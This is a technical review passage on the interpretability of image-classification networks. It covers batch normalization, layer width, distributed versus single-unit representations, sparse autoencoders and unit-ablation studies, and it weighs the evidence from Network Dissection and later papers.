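Batch normalization works on one unit at a time. It takes the unit's values $a_k$ over the current batch of images, subtracts their mean $\mu_k$ and divides by their standard deviation $\sigma_k$. Then it applies a scale $\gamma_k$ and a shift $\beta_k$ that the network learns:

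$$\hat{a}_k = \gamma_k \frac{a_k - \mu_k}{\sigma_k} + \beta_k$$

Zhou and colleagues suggest that batch normalization reduces the number of detectors because it "whitens" each layer's activations. This smooths out differences in scale and lets the network easily rotate its axes during training. The effect would then resemble that of the random rotations that removed most of conv5's detectors.

Batch normalization doesn't whiten activations in the strict sense. Whitening gives every unit a variance of 1 and removes all correlations between units, so that the covariance matrix is the identity $I$. White activations stay white under any rotation $Q$, because $Q I Q^T = I$, so whitening gives the network no reason to prefer one set of axes over another. *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Chen, Bei and Rudin, 2020) points out that batch normalization standardizes the units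 but doesn't decorrelate them. The paper reports fairly strong correlations between units after batch normalization in a ResNet-18.

Rotating normalized units can leave them no longer normalized. Suppose two units each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives variances of 1.5 and 0.5. Batch normalization therefore treats the unit axes differently from others, and so does the activation function that follows. Equal scales could still make it easier for training to mix units, but Zhou and colleagues didn't test this. One way to test it is to search for a rotation of the normalized conv5 that brings the missing detectors back.

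Even full whitening need not make units harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues replaced one batch normalization layer with whitening followed by a learned rotation, which aligned selected axes with chosen concepts such as "airplane" or "bed". These axes separated their concepts from others better than the best single units of the standard network. After one extra pass of training, accuracy on Places365 was within 1 percentage point of the original for all four architectures tested. Whitening leaves the choice of axes open, so interpretability depends on how they are chosen. Chen and colleagues needed labelled example images for each concept and aligned only a few axes at a time.

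The ranking of architectures also counts against a general rule that batch normalization destroys interpretability, since ResNet uses it and had the most unique detectors. But ResNet is much deeper than AlexNet and has far more units in its last layer, and these differences may outweigh any harm from batch normalization.

Comparisons within one architecture mostly agree with the original finding. Zhou, Sun and colleagues added batch normalization to AlexNet and found less class-specific information in single units throughout the convolutional layers. Morcos and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and found that units had much lower class selectivity with batch normalization, but higher mutual information with the classes, a measure that also counts partial evidence about many classes.

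However, lower class selectivity doesn't have to mean fewer concept detectors. A perfect lamp detector would respond to bedrooms, living rooms and hotel rooms, and so score low on class selectivity. Morcos and colleagues note that they measured selectivity only for classes, not for features.

The most direct later comparison comes from Dreyer and colleagues, who trained VGG-13 with and without batch normalization. Clarity was 35.5% with it and 41.8% without it. Their ResNet-34 and ResNet-50, which also use batch normalization, scored higher than both, at 45.0% and 47.1%. As in 2017, batch normalization lowered the score within one architecture, but a different architecture scored higher even with it. The loss in VGG-13 disappeared when they trained without random cropping and flipping of the images. The network then scored slightly higher with batch normalization than without it, 35.6% against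 34.3%.

Batch normalization might make units less interpretable by keeping them active for more images, which is a simpler explanation than rotation. Normalized values centre on zero until the network learns a shift, so about half of them pass through ReLU and the unit responds to a wide range of images. Without normalization, a unit's average value before ReLU can more easily become strongly negative, so that the unit responds to only a few images. Dreyer and colleagues' results give this some support. A penalty on activity raised clarity from 35.6% to 48.0% with batch normalization and from 41.8% to 52.1% without it. But the penalty only narrowed the gap between the two networks from about 6 points to 4, so activity is at most part of the explanation.

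### Does a wider layer detect more concepts?

To test the effect of width, Zhou and colleagues removed AlexNet's fully connected layers and tripled conv5 from 256 to 768 units. They averaged each conv5 unit's activation map into one number and connected these 768 numbers directly to the scene classes. In another version they also tripled conv2, conv3 and conv4. Both networks' accuracy on Places365 scenes was within roughly 0.5 percentage points of the standard AlexNet's, but they had many more unique detectors in the widened layers. Widening conv5 to 1,024 or 2,048 units did not significantly increase the number of unique detectors further.

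Zhou et al. suggest that the plateau may occur because AlexNet can't separate any more factors, or because only a limited number of concepts help to classify scenes. Broden could also contribute to the plateau, since extra units may detect things that it has no label for.

The rise and the plateau could also come from how unique detectors are counted. Suppose 100 concepts are useful, 100 of every 256 units are detectors, and each detector matches one of the concepts at random. The expected number of unique detectors is then 63 with 256 units, 95 with 768, 98 with 1,024 and almost 100 with 2,048. The count rises steeply and then levels off, although the share of units that detect something stays the same. Morcos and colleagues raised a related concern about the 2017 paper, that if a fixed fraction of units is selective for concepts, larger networks automatically have more such units.

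The experiment also changed things other than width. Removing the fully connected layers removed their dropout, and connecting conv5 directly to the classes may itself encourage units that are informative on their own. A comparison with a 256-unit network that had the same direct connection would have isolated the effect of width, but Zhou and colleagues don't report one.

Later studies looked at the quality of typical units instead of counting concepts. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) tested how well people could interpret units from different networks and found that the average differed only slightly between networks. Dreyer and colleagues found more redundancy in large, wide networks such as ResNet-101, and more units that respond to several unrelated things in narrow ones such as ResNet-18. Extra width can therefore make units more specific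 up to a point, after which many of the added units detect the same things as existing ones.

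## Does one unit hold a concept, or is it spread over many?

Network Dissection compares individual units with individual concepts. Zhou and colleagues chose this design even though they expected the layers inside a network to be "partially nonlocal", since earlier studies had found that a concept often matches a combination of units. The design lets them measure how close a layer comes to being fully disentangled, with every unit matching one concept. However, the method can't distinguish a concept represented by a group of units from one the network never learned.

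### Composition and superposition

Olah (2023) argues in *Distributed Representations* that people use the word "distributed" for two different things, composition and superposition. He illustrates them with an example from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe, in which units that are either on or off represent coloured shapes. With four colours and four shapes, there are sixteen possible objects.

| Code | Units needed | What turns a unit on | IoU of a unit with "red" |
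|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 16 | One object, such as a red circle | 0.25 |
| Compositional | 8 | One colour or one shape | 1 |
| Dense | 4 | A mixture of eight objects | 0.2 |

(The last column counts objects instead of pixels. It takes the best-matching unit in the first two codes, and in the dense code a unit with two red objects among its eight.)

In the compositional code, a red circle turns on the "red" unit and the "circle" unit. The object is spread over two units, but each has a clear meaning, and Network Dissection would label both correctly. In the dense code, which is the most extreme form of superposition, each object has its own pattern of four units, and no unit means much by itself. In the local code, the "red circle" unit has a clear meaning but scores low for "red" because it covers only a quarter of the red things, so a low score doesn't have to mean that a unit's meaning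 is unclear.

Composition and superposition use the same space of patterns, so more of one leaves less room for the other. With $m$ on-off units there are $2^m$ patterns, and $n$ features that can occur in any combination need $2^n$, so $m$ must be at least $n$. But real features rarely occur in every combination. The eight units of the compositional code have 256 patterns, but the sixteen objects use only sixteen of them. A network can use some of the spare patterns for other features, as long as few features are present at once. For example, it might represent green by units A and B together and square by D and E together, in which case the clear meanings belong to combinations of units rather than to single units.

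Olah mentions but sets aside a third case, in which a layer is just a rotated version of one whose units each have a single meaning. Rotation also spreads every concept over many units, but it doesn't let the layer store extra features.

### Do combinations match concepts better than single units?

Fong and Vedaldi (2018) first argue in *Net2Vec* that at least some concepts must share units, because a layer usually has far fewer units than there are concepts in a complex scene. This is plausible, but it depends on how many concepts the network needs, which nobody knows. Broden has 1,197 concepts and conv5 has 256 units, but a network might classify ImageNet photographs well without most of those concepts.

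Their experiments are stronger evidence. They kept Network Dissection's 0.5% threshold $T_k$ and, for each of 682 concepts with outlined regions, learned a weight $w_k$ for every unit in the layer:

$$M(x; w) = \sigma\left(\sum_k w_k \cdot \mathbb{1}[A_k(x) > T_k]\right)$$

The bracketed term is 1 where unit $k$ exceeds its threshold and 0 elsewhere, and $\sigma$ maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1. The combination marks a position if this value is above one half, which happens when the weights of the active units add up to more than zero. Fong and Vedaldi chose the best single unit and learned the weights on one set of images, then scored the unit and the combination on another.

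In an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, the combinations did better on average. At conv5 they matched or beat the best unit for 75.7% of concepts, and for some colours they scored up to four times as high as single units. When Fong and Vedaldi limited how many conv5 units a combination could use, performance peaked at 8 units for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. A combination can always copy the best unit by giving the others a weight of zero, so for the remaining 24.3% of concepts, training must have failed to find weights that good. Fong and Vedaldi attribute these failures to concepts with few training examples and to very small objects.

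Combinations of units score higher on colours partly because they can cover more area. The threshold leaves each unit on for only 0.5% of pixels, so a single unit's IoU can't exceed about 0.06 for a colour that covers 9% of them. Eight units that are on in different places can cover 4% and reach 0.44, even if each responds to the colour no more reliably than that single unit.

A second task avoids this problem. Fong and Vedaldi averaged each unit's activation map, without a threshold, and used the averages to decide whether an image contained the concept at all. Combinations of units did at least as well as the best single unit for 88.1% of concepts at conv5. Most categories of concept came close to their best performance with about 50 units, and scenes did so with about 15.

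This doesn't show that the network has a "dog" feature spread over fifty units. Several units might each detect something narrower, such as a dog's head or white fur, and the learned weights could combine these into Broden's broad label "dog". Olah gives the same warning about the local code, where a weighted sum can pick out everything red although the code has no feature for red. One of Fong and Vedaldi's own examples supports this explanation. Unit 66 of conv5 responds to sheep, horses and cows, but it seems to detect the torso of a farm animal rather than three separate concepts.

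Units that match a concept well on their own also tend to get more weight when units are combined to represent it. For 82% of the concepts, a conv5 unit's IoU correlated significantly with the positive weight it received in the combination. A single-unit label is therefore often correct, but it identifies only part of where the concept is represented.

Combining units helped self-supervised networks more (five to six times the single-unit score) than supervised ones (two to four times). Zhou and colleagues had found few object detectors in self-supervised networks, perhaps partly because these networks spread their representation of each object over more units.

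### Do people find learned directions easier to recognise?

Unlike *Net2Vec*, dictionary learning doesn't need labelled concepts. It looks for directions that describe a layer's activations compactly. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, tested whether people find such directions easier to recognise than units. They recruited 481 people for three experiments and analysed the answers of the 392 who passed the attention checks and met the other criteria.

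The researchers used non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates a table of activations $A$ (a row for each input and a column for each unit) by a product $ZD^\top$ of two matrices with no negative entries. The columns of $D$ are the new directions, and $Z$ holds the amount of each direction in each input. For each of 80 units per network, they took the 300 images that activated it most, learned ten directions from the whole layer's activations on those images, and kept the one that was most often the strongest.

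Participants saw nine images that strongly activated the unit or direction and nine that activated it weakly. They then chose which of two new images belonged with the strongly activating ones, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Experiment | Network | Learned directions | Units |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | ResNet50 | 83.5% | 78.8% |
| II | ResNet50 | 85.1% | 76.2% |
| III | VGG16 | 81.5% | 77.1% |

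In experiment I, participants could sometimes answer without seeing the pattern, for instance when all the weak images showed monkeys and so did one of the new images. For experiments II and III, the researchers therefore drew the weak images from categories similar to those of the strong ones, but they report that this only partly solved the problem. The directions became easier to recognise in deeper layers (correlations of 0.35 in ResNet50 and 0.38 in VGG16), while the units showed no significant trend.

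The gap of 4 to 9 percentage points is convincing for typical units. But the 80 units were sampled broadly rather than chosen as good detectors, so we can't tell from the experiments whether a learned direction would beat conv5's lamp unit. Participants also never saw images that activated a unit moderately, which is a weakness of the human check of Network Dissection's labels too.

Colin and colleagues then measured how close the directions lie to single units. For a direction $d$ in a layer of $p$ units, the score is

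$$H(d) = \frac{\sqrt{p} - \lVert d \rVert_1 / \lVert d \rVert_2}{\sqrt{p} - 1}$$

where $\lVert d \rVert_1$ is the sum of the direction's weights and $\lVert d \rVert_2$ is its length. The score is 1 if the direction uses a single unit and 0 if it uses all of them equally. The average was 0.40 in ResNet50 and 0.45 in VGG16. In a layer of 256 units, a direction spread evenly over 100 units would score 0.40, and one spread over about 86 would score 0.45. Real weights are uneven, so a few units may dominate, but the directions in both networks are clearly a long way from single units.

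The difference is small but statistically significant, and the researchers take it as a sign of more superposition in ResNet50. A rotation would also lower the score, so the difference alone can't establish superposition. Under either explanation, comparisons between networks can depend on whether people judge units or directions. ResNet50 was easier to interpret than VGG16 by directions (85.1% against 81.5%), but not by units (76.2% against 77.1%). In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin and colleagues therefore call the exclusive reliance on units a flaw in the model comparisons that began with Network Dissection. A ranking of architectures by unique detectors partly reflects how well each network's features line up with its units.

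### How well do sparse autoencoders do?

Sparse autoencoders are now a common way to learn such directions. They turn a layer's activations $e$ into a longer list of numbers $z$, most of them zero, and then try to rebuild $e$ from it:

$$z = \sigma(W_{enc}(e - b_{pre}) + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{e} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{pre}$$

Here $\sigma$ is an activation function, and the columns of $W_{dec}$ are the learned directions. Training rewards accurate reconstructions and few active entries, regardless of whether the directions mean anything to a person.

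In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) tested 27 combinations of autoencoder type, image model and dataset. The autoencoders reproduced 89–99% of the variance in the activations. To test whether individual directions were interpretable, the researchers gave a language model captions of image patches, along with one direction's activation on each patch, and asked what the patches had in common. The language model then predicted the direction's activations on other images from their captions. The average correlation between predicted and true activations ranged from 0.02 to 0.43 across combinations. It was close to zero when the researchers shuffled the captions as a control.

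These scores are low, which may be partly because a caption leaves out much of what is in a patch. There is also limited human evidence to support the language model's scores. In a survey with 16 people and two directions, they correlated with people's scores at 0.62 over 14 images, with a confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87. Chiaburu and colleagues didn't test the units of the same networks, so their result doesn't contradict the finding that learned directions do better than units. But it means that an accurate reconstruction isn't evidence that the directions are meaningful.

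### Can labelled units explain a prediction?

Zhou and colleagues put their labels to use by explaining single predictions. They took the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-152 trained on Places365 and trained a linear classifier on it to recognise human actions. The score of a class is

$$s = \sum_n w_n x_n$$

where $x_n$ is the sum of unit $n$'s activation map and $w_n$ is the classifier's weight for that unit. They ranked the units by $w_n x_n$ and displayed the top ones with their labels. For a photograph classified as "fishing", these were detectors for a person, a tree, a river and water. In one mistake, the classifier took gardening for cutting vegetables, and a highly ranked unit had responded to the ground as if it were a table.

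The ranking is arithmetically exact because the products add up to the score, but the labels are open to doubt. A label describes where a unit's activation is in its top 0.5%, while $x_n$ also includes all the weak activations. If a unit's activation is 10 at one of 49 positions and 0.5 at the other 48, the weak activations supply 71% of the sum. Weak activations are common. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) examines 15 units of a GoogLeNet that Network Dissection had labelled as bus detectors. Each was active to some degree for between 72% and 97% of images without a bus, although its average activation was 2.4 to 6.2 times as high for images with one.

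The classifier also picks the class with the highest score, and a unit that contributes a lot to "gardening" may contribute just as much to "cutting vegetables", in which case it doesn't explain why the classifier chose one over the other. Zhou and colleagues don't report how much of the score the displayed units account for. They also didn't remove those units to see whether the prediction changed, or test whether the explanations helped anyone predict the classifier's mistakes.

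### Do networks depend on selective units?

Removing units is a more direct test of whether a network uses them. Morcos and colleagues set units to zero one at a time and measured how the damage correlated with each unit's class selectivity. The correlation was 0.095 in a network for handwritten digits and −0.428 in one trained on CIFAR-10, where removing more selective units tended to do less damage, mainly in the early layers. In a ResNet trained on ImageNet, removing selective units did no more harm than removing others. They concluded that methods focused on highly selective units may be misleading.

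Zhou, Sun and colleagues replied that an average over all classes hides the effect. When they removed a unit that detects beds from an AlexNet trained on Places, overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on "youth hostel" and by 15 on "bedroom". These two classes account for roughly half of the total loss across all 365 classes. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on "waterfall" by 50 points. For more than half of the conv5 units, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points.

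The worst result out of 365 classes will look bad partly by chance, so the comparison with random directions is important. Zhou, Sun and colleagues rotated the layer, removed one direction, and rotated it back. The worst-hit class generally lost less accuracy than when they removed a unit. Network Dissection's scores also helped to predict which class would lose the most accuracy when a unit was removed. A simple classifier given only a unit's IoU with each concept named the right class for 38.7% of units in networks it hadn't been trained on, compared with 0.3% for random guessing.

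So both findings can be true. A unit can be vital for recognizing youth hostels but nearly irrelevant on average, and bed and lamp detectors can have modest class selectivity.

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) extended the test to small groups of units. They worked with the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained on Places365, and measured how well the network could tell ski resorts from all other scenes.

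| Units left in the layer | "Ski resort" accuracy (chance is 50%) | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All but the 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not reported |
| All but the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The four most important units detect snow, mountains, houses and trees. The other classes showed the same pattern. Removing each class's 20 most important units reduced average accuracy to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points.

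The network spreads "ski resort" over about twenty units, many of which have recognisable meanings and are also used for other scenes. Olah calls this composition. Bau, Zhu and colleagues found that the units with the highest IoU tend to be important for many classes, which helps explain why class selectivity is a poor guide to such units. One concept doesn't always belong to one unit, though. Several units in the layer match "airplane", and in a network that generates pictures of churches, removing the 20 units that best matched trees eliminated only 53% of the tree pixels.

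The fall to 53.5% shows that this network relies on the twenty removed units to recognise ski resorts, but not that the other 492 lack the information to do so. A network that always answered "not a ski resort" would score 50% on this test. Removing twenty units that support the class could push the network towards that answer even if the remaining units still carried enough information to recognise ski resorts. Retraining might have revealed that information, but Bau, Zhu and colleagues did none.

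Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, made a broader version of this objection. Ablation removes a unit from a network that learned to depend on it, so it can't show whether networks need to learn selective units in the first place. It can also miss something essential if several units carry copies of it. They therefore changed the training, by adding average class selectivity $\mu_{SI}$ to the quantity that training minimises:

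$$\text{loss} = -\sum_c y_c \log \hat{y}_c - \alpha\,\mu_{SI}$$

The first term is the usual penalty for wrong answers, and a negative $\alpha$ discourages selectivity. In a ResNet18 trained on small ImageNet pictures, average selectivity fell from 0.35 to 0.22 and accuracy rose from 51.6% to 53.6%. A ResNet20 on CIFAR-10 lost only about 2% of accuracy when its selectivity fell twentyfold. Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy in every network tested.

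These results are compatible with the ablations too. A network can depend on units that a differently trained network would not need, just as the rotated AlexNet kept its accuracy without most of its detectors. Because Leavitt and Morcos penalised selectivity for classes, their networks may still have had units that detected beds and snow.

The real disagreements are narrower. Zhou, Sun and colleagues describe class selectivity as strongly related to the loss of accuracy in the worst-hit class. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018), a review that Morcos co-wrote, puts the correlation at about −0.22 and calls it relatively weak. The correlation is negative because a loss of accuracy counts as a negative change. The review's description seems fairer, because a correlation of that size accounts for only about 5% of the variation. Although some selective units are critical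 for a class, many are not.

Results also conflict when researchers remove many units in sequence. Ranadive and colleagues found that removing the most class-selective units of a trained ResNet-50 did less harm than removing random ones. According to Leavitt and Morcos, the experiments in *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) suggest instead that selectivity is beneficial once enough units are removed to eliminate the redundant copies.

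The last dispute is whether the penalty removed selectivity or only moved it from single units into combinations of units. Leavitt and Morcos searched for the weighted sum of units with the highest class selectivity and found that this maximum fell as the penalty grew, so on the whole the selectivity hadn't just moved into combinations. But the maximum hardly changed in the last two convolutional layers, where Network Dissection finds most object detectors. The selective directions in those layers may well still exist, only rotated so that they no longer line up with single units.
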